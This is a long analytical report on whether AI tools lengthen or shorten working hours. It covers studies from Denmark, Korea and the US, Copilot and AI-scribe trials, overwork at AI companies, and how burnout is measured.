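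Newer users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. Watching takes attention even when nothing goes wrong, so a count of interventions misses part of the load. In Wu and colleagues' survey months later, 57% of developers still watched their agents' output and stepped in when needed.

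Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked more often than people interrupted it. If people give better agents harder work, some of the interruptions to their own work will come back.

When an agent stops, there can be a lot to read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that each prompt led to an average of around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading that much takes about ten minutes at 238 words a minute, the average adult reading speed that Long and colleagues cite. Four agents that each stopped twice an hour would produce 80 minutes of reading every hour, so the developer in the example would have to skim to keep to three minutes per stop.

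## What happens to the time AI saves

A developer whose agents do several hours of work in one hour could finish her week early, take longer breaks, do the same work more carefully or start something new. At the company Ranganathan and Ye studied, people mostly started something new, and the researchers think this leads people to start still more.

### How extra effort becomes normal

When AI speeds up a task, colleagues and managers notice and come to expect that speed. To keep up, people rely on AI more, which lets them attempt a wider range of tasks. This adds work and makes speed matter even more. Ye told Counts that expectations can rise gradually because the first extra efforts feel exciting and self-chosen. Expectations may rise without anyone ever deciding to raise them.

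Ye said that a "vicious cycle can form", which is more cautious than saying she observed one. Eight months at one company is long enough to see expectations rise, but probably too short to see the whole cycle repeat several times. Evidence from elsewhere mostly concerns the first step, in which AI raises expectations. In Korn Ferry's survey, about half of professionals said AI had increased the number of tasks expected of them. It is harder to tell whether higher expectations then make people rely on AI more. At the software company that ordered its engineers to double their output, nearly everyone ended up using AI, but the order also required them to use it.

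Eric Buesing, a partner at McKinsey, expects something similar with AI agents. In *The AI productivity paradox*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports Buesing's view that people now build agents for fun on nights and weekends, and that employers will eventually demand this as normal output. Workers would then have to keep building agents to meet expectations they had helped to create. Buesing had read Ranganathan and Ye's article and largely agreed with it, so his view is not independent support for theirs.

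The cycle only starts if other people notice the speed. Someone who finishes a report on Wednesday but hands it in on Friday gives her manager no reason to expect more. The cycle should also slow down once the remaining tasks are ones AI can't help with, or once nobody wants more of the product. Ye warns employers that they may not recognise the limit when they reach it. Constant switching and lost rest can impair people's judgement and lead to errors, and a company may struggle to tell a real productivity gain from a pace its staff can't sustain.

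### When faster tasks shorten the week

Someone who does ten four-hour tasks a week works 40 hours. If AI cuts each task to three hours, the same ten take 30 hours. The week stays shorter as long as the number of tasks rises by less than a third, because 13⅓ tasks would take 40 hours again.

If AI cuts the time per task by a share *s*, hours stay the same when output rises by *s*/(1 − *s*). A 20% cut allows 25% more output in the same hours, and a 50% cut allows double the output. The time per task has to include checking. If AI cuts a four-hour task to two hours but checking the result takes an hour and a half, the saving is half an hour, and output only has to rise by a seventh to use it up.

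The same arithmetic shows that the Berkeley cycle can add a lot of work without making the week much longer. In this invented example, a worker's targets rise each time she gets faster:

| Stage | Hours per task | Tasks per week | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| First months with AI | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Manager raises the target | 3 | 13 | 39 |
| She relies on AI more | 2.5 | 13 | 32.5 |
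| Manager raises the target again | 2.5 | 17 | 42.5 |

By the end, her workload has grown by 70% and her hours by about 6%, though for most of that time she worked a shorter week than before she had AI. If surveyed in the first months, she would have been among the people who save ten hours a week, but by the end she would have reported working longer than before.

Anine Aarvold Harto, the Norwegian systems developer whom Jacobs quoted, said a task that used to take two days now takes her two hours, a much larger saving. Assuming eight-hour days, she does that task eight times faster. If all her work sped up this much, she could do a 40-hour week's work in five hours, or would have to produce eight times as much to fill the week.

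Few jobs speed up so evenly. Suppose Harto's two-day task comes up once a week and AI makes no difference to her other 24 hours of work. Her week would fall to 26 hours, and her employer would need seven more such tasks to fill it again. With only two more, she would work 30 hours. Since she doesn't get the time off, her employer presumably finds enough for her to do. It is unclear how much more she produces, or whether the extra work is as useful as the original task.

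AI usually seems to save time unevenly across tasks. In the Korean survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, the task on which AI saved a person the most time accounted for about 70% of their total time saved.

### Who decides how much is enough

Workers set part of the target themselves. At the Berkeley company they often took on more without being asked, and Danish workers seem to do much the same on a smaller scale. Of the chatbot users Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed in late 2024, 85% said they put the time they saved into other tasks. About 30% spent more time on the task AI had sped up, perhaps to do it better, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Respondents could apparently give more than one answer. These figures don't show how freely people chose, since someone who has watched colleagues lose their jobs has good reason to hide that a week's work now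 takes her four days.

Managers can turn time savings directly into targets, but more often they probably assign the next project. Mike Manos, chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, told Lichtenberg that his team had finished a product in six months that had been on course to take two to three years. He then moved the developers to other projects.

Manos also said that eight hours of work had shrunk to two, "but now I can get 20 hours of work". Taken literally, 20 hours of the old work would now take five, which would still leave his staff with a short day. He was probably speaking loosely, but it is a common mistake to assume that a large rise in output by itself means a longer day, or even a full one.

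Competition limits how much of the saved time managers can give back to their staff. Suppose two translation agencies halve the time a job takes. If one sends its staff home at lunchtime and the other cuts its prices and delivers in half the time, the first will probably lose clients until it matches the other's prices and delivery times. Clients then get cheaper translations sooner, while the translators still work a full day.

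*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence for this in American data. Working hours rose more with exposure to AI where companies faced strong competition for customers, and also where a few employers dominated local hiring, so that workers could not easily leave for a better offer. Economists generally expect people to want more free time as they become better off. If customers and shareholders get most of the gain from AI, workers don't become much better off and have less reason to cut their hours.

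Jiang and colleagues compare the result with the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 prediction that more efficient engines would lead people to burn more coal. Efficiency made each unit of power cheaper, so more uses for it became worthwhile. By the same logic, when an hour of work produces more, employers find more work worth assigning.

Neil Thompson, the MIT innovation researcher whom the BBC quoted in August, also doubts that companies will turn efficiency into free time. "People assume that 20% less work means four-day weeks," he said, according to TechSpot. "But new work emerges." He predicts new tasks, more oversight and higher expectations. A 20% saving disappears completely only if output rises by a quarter or people spend the freed day on work that adds no output, such as supervising the AI. Thompson's remark doesn't establish how often that happens, which would have to be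 measured.

### What studies of working hours have found

Jiang and colleagues report the largest increase in hours. They used the American Time Use Survey, in which each person keeps a diary for one day, so it should capture unpaid work in the evening. They left out the technology sector and compared 2022 with 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch. Workers in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure to generative AI gained 3.75 hours of work a week and lost 3.85 hours of leisure, relative to workers in one at the 25th. The increase in work did not appear in occupations whose members already worked 45 hours or more a week.

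The 3.75-hour gap is about 11% of the average working week in the sample, which is hard to believe as an effect of using chatbots in 2023. *Exposure* here means how far ChatGPT could help with an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone used it. If the share of people using AI was 40 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation, each of those extra users would have had to work over nine hours more every week to produce that average gap. AI could also lengthen the hours of people who don't use it, if they have to compete with those who do, but probably not by that much within a year.

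Some other change in office jobs between 2022 and 2023 may explain the increase. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely desk jobs, which were still adjusting after the pandemic. Jiang and colleagues account for differences between industries and states in each year, but not for a change that affected desk workers across all of them. However, the increase was larger in states where people searched for ChatGPT more often, which supports their interpretation.

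Their longer comparison, from 2004 to 2023, gives a smaller figure. Across occupations, the same difference in exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or 1.15 hours after they allowed for permanent differences between occupations. Most of those years came before generative AI, so the result mainly concerns older kinds of AI. The leisure people lost was mostly time spent relaxing, socialising or travelling rather than in front of a screen.

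In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in hours. They linked their survey to official monthly records and followed the same people from before ChatGPT's launch until December 2024. They could have detected an average effect of more than 2% in either direction, or about 45 minutes in a 37-hour week. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saving at 3%. If users had shortened their working hours by that much, the drop should have been detectable.

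AI has not changed Danish workers' pay on average so far either, even for those who get more done with it. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than similar people without it, but that gap existed before ChatGPT. Pay was also flat for daily users, for those who said they saved more than an hour a day and for those who had taken on new AI-related tasks. Almost 98% of users said chatbots had made no difference to their earnings.

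The Danish records contain the hours that employers report, which probably leave out much of the unpaid work that salaried workers do in the evening. The study is therefore strong evidence that chatbots didn't change paid hours, but weaker evidence about the evening prompts that Ye heard about.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) has better evidence on evening work, at least for email. Sixty-six large companies gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to a randomly chosen half of 7,137 workers and withheld it from the rest for six months. Microsoft's activity records showed how long the workers spent in its programs.

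| Hours per week | Average before the trial | Effect of getting Copilot | Effect of using it regularly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Blocks of time without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Video meetings | 5.2 | No clear change | No clear change |

The last column shows the estimated effect on people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had been given it. They spent about 50 fewer minutes a week on email outside working hours and replied to about as many conversations as before. This is almost the reverse of ActivTrak's finding that people spent far more time in email and chat after they took up AI. The trial assigned Copilot at random, so it is much better evidence about this tool than ActivTrak's finding.

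It is less clear how people used the time they saved. Dillon and colleagues count any half hour or more of the regular working day without Outlook activity as "concentration time", so it could include breaks as well as focused work. People didn't clearly write more documents or spend more time in meetings. They may have worked in programs that Microsoft couldn't monitor, and the trial didn't measure their total hours. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, though a company trying to promote its product would probably have wanted a bigger result than faster email.

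Dillon and colleagues suggest that people changed the parts of their work they could change alone. Anyone can answer email faster, but shortening a weekly meeting requires everyone in it to agree. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. If this explanation is right, individual time savings will stay small and scattered until whole teams reorganise their work, which is when managers are most likely to set new targets.

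The Korean survey suggests that the time AI saves leads to less work. In May and June 2025, 5,512 workers reported how AI had changed the time each of their tasks took. Those who had used AI in the previous week said it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, although around half had saved almost nothing. People who saved more time did not produce more (the correlation was 0.008).

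*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* concludes that workers spent most of the time they saved on leisure at work. The figures only partly support this. If people actively work for 90% of the workday, a 3.8% cut in that work frees about 3.4% of the day, but the share of the day spent on leisure rose by only 1.3 percentage points. Other tasks or earlier finishes must account for the rest. A correlation of zero also doesn't mean that output stayed the same, because everyone's output could have risen by the same amount. People also had to estimate both figures from memory, and errors in memory push a correlation towards zero.

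### Why the results differ

| Study | Period | Comparison | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 2022–2023 | More and less exposed US occupations | 3.75 more a week |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Up to December 2024 | Danish chatbot users and non-users | None above 2% |
| Dillon and colleagues | September 2023 to October 2024 | Workers with and without Copilot | 1.3 fewer on email, total unknown |
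| *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* | May and June 2025 | Korean users' own estimates | 3.8% less active work |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure working time. American diaries can include work done at home, Danish records mostly cover paid hours, and the Korean survey asked about active work without breaks. If a Korean office worker finished her tasks sooner and chatted with colleagues until six, her active work time would fall but her paid hours could stay the same, so the Danish and Korean results could both be true of her.

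The American result is harder to reconcile with the others. Danish employers can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, so inflexible employment law probably doesn't explain the difference. American workers may have less power to refuse extra work, which would fit what Jiang and colleagues found about local hiring. But their study is the only one of the four that did not observe whether anyone used AI. Until someone repeats it with data on actual use, the Danish study and the Copilot trial deserve more weight on how chatbots affected working hours.

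These four studies deserve less weight as evidence of what AI is doing now, because they all ended by June 2025, before most people had agents that could work unattended. The average saving was 3 or 4%, so the working week would barely have been shorter even if everyone had taken all of it as free time. Someone in Harto's position saves far more on a single task, and none of these studies shows what employers do when savings of that size become common.

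### Should the working week get shorter?

In 2026, OpenAI argued for testing a four-day week at full pay because AI would speed up work enough to make it possible. To go from 40 hours to 32 without producing less, people have to save 20% of the time their work takes. The savings in Denmark and Korea were far smaller. But if the frontline workers in BCG's more recent survey who reported saving a full day a week are right, many of them could already work four days and produce as much as before.

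Some coverage treated OpenAI's proposal as hypocritical. TweakTown's *OpenAI, Meta and Google workers say AI jobs mean 90-hour weeks* reports a former employee's remark that OpenAI never tried a four-day week while they worked there. The employee left in 2025, before OpenAI made the proposal, so the remark can't show that the company ignored its own advice.

In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the *Relentless* podcast that technology had long promised people leisure, but a "four-hour workweek" had never arrived on a mass scale, and he did not expect AI to change this. According to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says AI won't shorten the workweek* (2026), he thinks people always want more, judge themselves against others, and like to feel useful. He expects everyone to be "much busier than we thought we were supposed to be" and to complain about it, but to be secretly happy.

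Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to*, took this to mean that the working week would never get shorter. But Altman's example was a *four-hour* week, so he could be right even if most people moved to a four-day week. His forecast does not strictly contradict his company's proposal, although it is odd to recommend shorter weeks while predicting that people would rather be busy.

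Altman's claim that wants grow with abilities is plausible and close to what Thompson and Jevons argued. His claim about secret happiness is much weaker. Ye described nearly the reverse, with people enjoying the work in the moment and recognizing the strain in hindsight. In the Korean survey, job satisfaction rose about five times as much with each percent of time saved as with each percent of extra output. TechSpot also objected that Altman seemed to assume everyone has a creative and satisfying career.

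A commentary in Fortune (2026) cites the writer's own 2018 research, which partly fits what Altman said. When workers were asked how many days a week they would choose to work if their pay stayed the same, only 4% said none, so most people do seem to want to work. But the most popular answer was four days (34%), ahead of the standard five (28%).

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, was blunter at a staff meeting in July, which the press reported in August. An employee asked whether soaring productivity meant the company could bring back "Meta Days", a cancelled scheme that, according to TechSpot, had given people a few extra days off. Bosworth called the question "very dumb", according to The Next Web's *Meta’s CTO told employees to stop asking for more time off* (2026). He said he hoped staff would use the time to do "even more and cooler stuff" for Meta's users, and that he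 did the same with an extra hour himself, according to TechRadar.

The three extra days off that the employee asked for would take up only about 1.3% of a 230-day working year, less than half the average saving that Danish chatbot users reported. Meta could very probably have granted them without losing output if its productivity had risen as much as the question assumed. Bosworth objected to using the gain for time off at all.

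Other executives expect to use the saved time to grow. Tim Walsh, who heads the accounting and consulting firm KPMG in the United States, told Lichtenberg that cutting a six-hour task to two hours would let the firm do more work, and that he expected to employ more people as a result. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that workers should get the time back instead.

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast that people would work about 15 hours a week by 2030. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey told Fortune (2023) that people could have taken past productivity gains entirely as leisure but went on working, perhaps because they preferred higher incomes. He added that such choices depend on institutions as well as personal preferences. Institutions matter for the 34% who would choose a four-day week, because few of them can decide on their own to take Fridays off while their employer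 and its competitors still work five days.

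## Working hours inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google

Few people have better access to AI tools than the staff of the companies that make them. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that more than 92% of its technical staff used Codex, its coding agent, and that engineers who used it completed about 70% more pull requests. The people the BBC interviewed in August 2026 described their working weeks getting longer, although these companies should have been the first to see shorter weeks if faster work were enough to produce them.

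### What staff told the BBC

The former OpenAI employee who had worked at least 70 hours most weeks told the BBC about regular crisis meetings and weekend work. According to TechSpot, harsh performance reviews could end with people suddenly losing their jobs. The former employee also said they went in on Saturdays or Sundays to catch up or check that nothing had broken. Allwork.Space's *AI Promised A Four-Day Workweek. Tech Workers Say They’re Working 90-Hour Weeks* (2026) presents this as a description of OpenAI, but in TechSpot's version it follows the person's account of their current job at a start-up, so it could refer to either employer.

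The sprints at OpenAI and Anthropic could mean working more than 90 hours over seven days, as Andersen specifies, or about 13 hours a day without a day off. None of the outlets reported how many employees take part in a sprint or how many sprints take place each year, and typical hours depend on both. Suppose an engineer works 48 weeks a year, with 60 hours in an ordinary week and 90 in a sprint week. She would average 62.5 hours a week with one four-week sprint a year and 67.5 with three. The 60 hours and the number of sprints are invented for this example. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC's requests for comment.

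At Meta, a current and a former employee said the company had "drafted" people onto AI teams with little warning. The former employee said anyone who refused had to quit, and the work had no clear end. Staff described late nights, weekend work and feeling on call even when they were not working. Meta declined to comment.

Meta's draft of staff into AI work had been a public controversy for two months by then. In April, Meta was moving top engineers into a new Applied AI organisation. According to The Star's *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026), the organisation's long-term aim was for AI agents to do most of the work of building, testing and shipping Meta's products while people monitored them. The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026) reports that roughly 6,500 engineers and product managers were moved. Most learned of it from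 a surprise email, and their new job was to produce coding puzzles that Meta's models could not yet solve.

Stan (2026) reported in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* that the unit was in open revolt by mid-June, and that even Bosworth, the chief technology officer, had called the reorganisation "atrocious". Someone interrupted a livestreamed staff meeting with an outburst of swearing, according to Kanchwala, in *'Most People Find The Work Soul-Crushing'*, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged the distress in a memo. Later that month Meta told staff it would "defer to each individual's choice" about whether to stay on the work. The June complaints were mostly about tedious tasks and lack of choice. People can find data labelling miserable even in a 40-hour week, so the revolt is weak evidence of the long hours that staff described to the BBC.

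Amin Shali, who left Google in May, is the only BBC interviewee the other outlets name. He said that after Google shifted processors and memory to AI projects, other internal engineering systems failed more often and engineers had to work through the night to fix them. His sleep and health have improved since he left. He also said heavy use of AI tools at large companies puts too much pressure on engineers. Google declined to comment.

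These accounts come from a few people, most of them anonymous and several of them former employees. Staff who might lose their jobs have good reason to stay anonymous, but outsiders then cannot tell which teams they worked on or how senior they were. People who leave a company have often had a worse time there than those who stay. The accounts are good evidence that some staff work extremely long hours, but they don't show how many do.

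### Other reports of long hours

Earlier reporting makes the BBC's figures easier to believe. In the summer of 2025, sources told *Wired* that OpenAI staff often worked up to 80 hours a week, according to Futurism. That October, *The Wall Street Journal* interviewed researchers at several leading AI companies. Its article, which also ran in the Indian newspaper *Mint* as *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025), described a "relentless grind" among a core group of researchers and executives, some of whom worked 80 to 100 hours a week. Some of those interviewed gave their names, unlike most of the BBC's sources. Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that everyone was working all the time and there was no natural stopping point.

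PYMNTS summarized the *Journal* article under the headline *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, which generalized this core group's hours to AI teams as a whole. Axios was more careful in *Overwork is so back* (2025), noting that such hours seemed limited to a small set of highly paid experts. These companies employ thousands of other people in engineering, sales, support and administration, and there is no good evidence on how long they work.

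In July 2025, Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, published a more detailed account of a sprint in which his team built and launched Codex in seven weeks. Entrepreneur's *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* lists 17 people on the team: eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two marketing and sales managers and a project manager. French-Owen got to the office at seven in the morning, was up until eleven or midnight most nights and worked most weekends, according to Gizmodo's *An Engineer's Diary Reveals the Human Cost*. Working from seven until eleven every weekday would come to 80 hours. He must have spent some of that time eating, commuting and looking after a newborn, but with weekends added, a 90-hour week is plausible.

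Orosz (2025) wrote in *The Pulse #142* that weeks of 80 hours or more were becoming normal at AI start-ups, compared with the former OpenAI employee's 50 to 60 hours. One start-up, Sonatic, advertised a job that required people to be on site seven days a week and came with free housing.

### The race, the staffing and the tools

Competition between AI companies is the most obvious reason for the long hours. A model loses much of its value if a rival releases a better one a month earlier, so these companies gain more from finishing early than most employers do. In February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on its Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity, according to Fortune (2025). That December, Fortune reported on an eight-week "code red" at OpenAI to fend off Google. The companies also compete for customers. 商傳媒's *矽谷AI人才「大出走」成新興勢力 內部高壓與監管隱憂浮現*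 (2026) notes that Anthropic and the data company Palantir send engineers to work at clients' offices, which adds to those engineers' workload.

Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, described the pressure of that work in Interconnects' *Burning out*. He thinks the standard for models keeps rising, while each improvement takes more effort or computing power to find. When ChatGPT came out, the later part of training had two or three stages. Now teams coordinate many streams of work to produce a few models a year, and each person has to keep more technical detail in mind. Lambert, a former college rower, compares this with training for elite sport, though he thinks many researchers have yet to learn the value of rest. His writing and his ability to spot technical dead ends get worse as he tires.

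Managers also lengthen hours through decisions about staff and equipment. Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May 2026. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, some teams lost 30 to 40% of their people and struggled with their workloads, and others lost key engineers to data labelling. If a team's work stays the same, each person left has 43% more to do after a 30% loss and 67% more after a 40% loss. People who had worked 40 hours a week would need to work 57 or 67 to keep up, unless they became faster. Shali's night shifts also resulted from a management decision about which projects got Google's hardware.

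Expectations about AI influenced these decisions even where nobody was using it. Meta had planned to shrink teams by as much as 60% because it expected AI to make up for the lost staff, though it dropped the plan for a second round of cuts in November. A manager who overestimates what AI can do may leave a team too small for its work, and the team will then work longer hours however good its tools are. This is probably the part of these accounts most relevant to other employers, since any company can cut staff too early.

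There is less evidence that using AI tools lengthens the hours at these companies. Employees told the BBC that the tools had not reduced the work expected of them and that their employers often wanted more. In an article on building software with Codex, OpenAI wrote that as the agent produced more code, people's capacity to check it became the bottleneck. A reader who had worked in AI for about seven years commented under Lambert's essay that the tools made overwork worse. They described a false feeling of progress from managing six Claude sessions and three Codex sessions in the hope of finishing ten tasks by lunchtime. This resembles what Ranganathan and Ye saw, but it is only one person's comment.

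If OpenAI needed only a fixed amount of code, Codex should have shortened the working week. If OpenAI's 70% figure is accurate, an engineer who used to spend 70 hours on a set of pull requests could finish the same number in about 41. The real saving is probably smaller, because coding is only part of the job and too few engineers work without Codex to make a good comparison group. But even a large saving would not reduce hours if the aim is to stay ahead of Google, whose engineers also have fast tools.

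The race to build better models and the staff cuts would lengthen hours at these companies even if nobody there used AI. Accounts such as those of 90-hour weeks at Anthropic are therefore weak evidence of how AI tools affect hours in ordinary offices. An accountant whose firm buys ChatGPT is not trying to beat a rival model, and her firm is unlikely to move her overnight to a team that writes puzzles for AI models. She might still end up with more work, for the reasons found at the Berkeley company.

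### Long hours before AI tools

Silicon Valley worked long hours well before generative AI. KQED's *Hustle Culture is Back in Silicon Valley* describes the current schedules as a return to pre-pandemic habits, and Axios mentions a long tradition of sleeping at the office. In November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, Elon Musk told Twitter's staff to commit to an "extremely hardcore" culture or leave. The 996 schedule, 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, spread from Chinese technology companies that had adopted it years earlier.

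Codex could not have caused the team's overwork during the sprint, because the team had not yet built it, though they may have used other coding assistants. French-Owen, who co-founded the data company Segment before joining OpenAI, also called the sprint the hardest he had worked in nearly a decade, which suggests that he had worked about as hard in the mid-2010s.

Hours seem to have risen again in 2025. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, found that San Francisco businesses were ordering more takeaway food at weekends than before. This suggests that more people were in the office on Saturdays, although some employers may only have started paying for more lunches. The timing does not help identify the cause, because coding agents spread in the same year that competition between AI companies intensified and the job market weakened.

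### Pay, choice and departures

Many of the people who work these hours defend them. The researchers in the *Journal* article said repeatedly that they chose to work this much, even though the pace had worn them down and kept them from family and friends. Josh Batson of Anthropic called his field "the most interesting scientific question in the world right now". French-Owen, who has since left OpenAI, described the Codex launch as one of the highlights of his career.

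Executives defend long hours too. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has spoken publicly about his own 90-hour weeks, according to InternetUA. Andrew Feldman, who runs the chipmaker Cerebras, finds it strange to think anyone could build something great in 38 hours a week. Both own part of their companies, so they gain more from an extra hour of work than most employees do.

Employees at the top, however, do share in the gains. Some researchers earn seven-figure sums and some have become multimillionaires, though several told the *Journal* they had no time to spend the money. Working these hours is also less of a free choice than it sounds if people believe they will fall behind by resting. Lambert thinks this is why the best researchers keep going. A doctoral student who read his essay on a Saturday night, after a day of catching up on research, wrote that nobody was forcing them, but that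 it felt like being "all in" or left out of the interesting projects.

The best-known departures of 2025 were mostly to direct rivals, although people driven away by long hours would be expected to choose calmer employers. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reported that rival companies used very high pay and strict non-compete clauses to keep researchers. That summer, after Meta had hired at least eight OpenAI researchers in about a week, OpenAI gave its staff a compulsory week off. Its research chief, Mark Chen, told them the company was "recalibrating comp", or adjusting their pay, according to The Decoder. The week off suggests that OpenAI's leaders saw exhaustion as a reason people might leave, but the pay offers suggest they did not think it was the main one.

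In 2026, more staff left OpenAI and Anthropic to found start-ups. 商傳媒 attributes this mainly to the cost of competing in large models, which pushes founders towards narrower products. Founding a company rarely means working shorter hours. None of these reports includes a turnover rate, and the news doesn't cover people who leave quietly for an easier job.

Lilian Weng, formerly of OpenAI, left Thinking Machines Lab, the AI start-up she co-founded, because of the pace. According to IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), she told colleagues in July 2026 that she had been ill more often in the past seven months than at any other time in her life and could no longer keep up with a start-up. The article also mentions Fidji Simo of OpenAI and Greg Yang of xAI, who stepped back for health reasons. Simo has a chronic circulatory condition and Yang has Lyme disease, so their cases are much weaker evidence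 about working hours.

Some of the strain in this field has little to do with hours. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had taken mental health leave, according to 이 (2026), in *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사*. The newspaper linked their distress to studying the dangers AI might pose to society.

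## Does using AI at work raise burnout?

Most research on AI and workload measures things that might lead to burnout, such as interruptions or evening work, rather than burnout itself. The Berkeley study, for example, didn't measure it. Medicine is the main exception. Several teams have tested AI scribes, programs that record a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft the notes, and burnout usually fell among the doctors who got one. So AI doesn't always make burnout worse, but these results may not hold for designers or programmers, because a scribe takes over a chore and gives doctors few new things to do.

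### How researchers measure burnout

People who take the Maslach Burnout Inventory, the best-known burnout questionnaire, rate how often they have certain feelings about their work, such as feeling emotionally drained. It gives separate scores for exhaustion, cynicism and sense of accomplishment, so someone can score high on exhaustion alone.

Many hospital surveys ask a single question instead. People apply their own definition of burnout and choose one of five answers, from enjoying their work to feeling completely burnt out, and any of the last three counts as burnout. The question is quick to answer, but someone who has had a bad month may choose the same answer as someone who has been exhausted for two years.

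Studies of AI in medicine measure burnout in different ways. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies covering 2,885 health professionals. None used the full Maslach inventory. Five used the Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index, which measures exhaustion and disengagement from other people, and three used the Mini-Z, which also covers stress and the work environment. "Less burnout" can therefore mean less exhaustion in one study and better working conditions in another.

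### Demands and resources

The job demands-resources model, which the psychologist Evangelia Demerouti and colleagues proposed in 2001, is a common explanation of why people burn out. *Demands* are the parts of a job that require effort, such as a heavy workload or angry customers, and over time they exhaust people. *Resources* are the parts that help people cope, such as control over their own schedule and support from colleagues. People who lack resources tend to become detached from their work. Resources also reduce the effect of high demands. A surgeon with a heavy workload and a good team, for example, may be less likely to burn out than a clerk with a moderate workload and no control over their work.

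AI can change both the demands of a job and the resources people have to meet them. At the company in the Berkeley study, it added demands when people took on extra tasks and kept prompting through lunch. It also gave them a resource, because they could try an idea without waiting for an engineer, but it may have weakened support from colleagues, because they relied on each other less.

The model does not predict which of these changes will be larger, and it can fit almost any result after the fact. It is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for forecasting whether AI will burn people out.

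### Trials of AI scribes

Randomised trials give the best evidence, because chance decides who gets the tool. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial of two AI scribes at the University of California, Los Angeles, with 238 outpatient doctors from 14 specialties. For two months from November 2024, a third of the doctors had Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third had Nabla, and the rest worked as usual. Doctors with a scribe used it in only about 30% of their visits.

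The other main trial followed 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system for 24 weeks. Most were doctors, and the rest were nurse practitioners and physician assistants. All of them eventually got an AI scribe called Abridge, but the researchers randomly chose who started first so they could compare clinicians who had it with those still waiting. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* gives the main results.

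| Effect of getting a scribe (95% confidence interval) | DAX Copilot, Los Angeles | Nabla, Los Angeles | Abridge, Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | −22 minutes a day (−33 to −10) |
| Exhaustion score | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) | −0.44 (−0.62 to −0.25) |

Both exhaustion scales span four points, but the Wisconsin score also includes disengagement from other people. When the Los Angeles researchers combined the results for the two scribes, exhaustion fell by 0.27 points, according to *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier version of the paper. Exhaustion was a secondary outcome in that trial, and the researchers want larger trials to confirm the drop.

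Doctors who got DAX Copilot saved almost no time on notes, yet their exhaustion fell at least as much as that of doctors who got Nabla. This is odd if scribes reduce burnout by saving time. Perhaps correcting a draft takes as long as writing a note but is less tiring, or perhaps doctors liked being able to look at their patients instead of the screen. One of the studies that Gong and colleagues reviewed fits the first explanation. The 162 doctors in that study used GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages and reported less workload and exhaustion, though they saved no time (Sucharitrak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*).

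The doctors also knew whether they had a scribe, which may have made scribes look better than they are. People who have just got a tool they wanted may rate their whole job more kindly for a while, and doctors in the comparison group may have been disappointed not to get one.

In the Wisconsin trial, AI scribes saved time more clearly during the working day than outside it. Clinicians with a scribe seemed to spend half an hour less a day on work outside working hours, but a few extreme values accounted for much of that difference. Without them, the saving fell to 11 minutes, which could be due to chance (Afshar and Baumann, 2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*). The time saved on notes barely changed after a similar correction.

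The share of clinicians with high exhaustion seems to have fallen from 56.1% to 35.4%. This is compatible with a fall of only 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5, because the cut-off for high exhaustion was 2.33 and the average burnout score at the start was 2.49. Many people were close to the cut-off, so a modest improvement took them below it. Studies that report only the percentage of people with burnout can exaggerate small changes in this way, in either direction.

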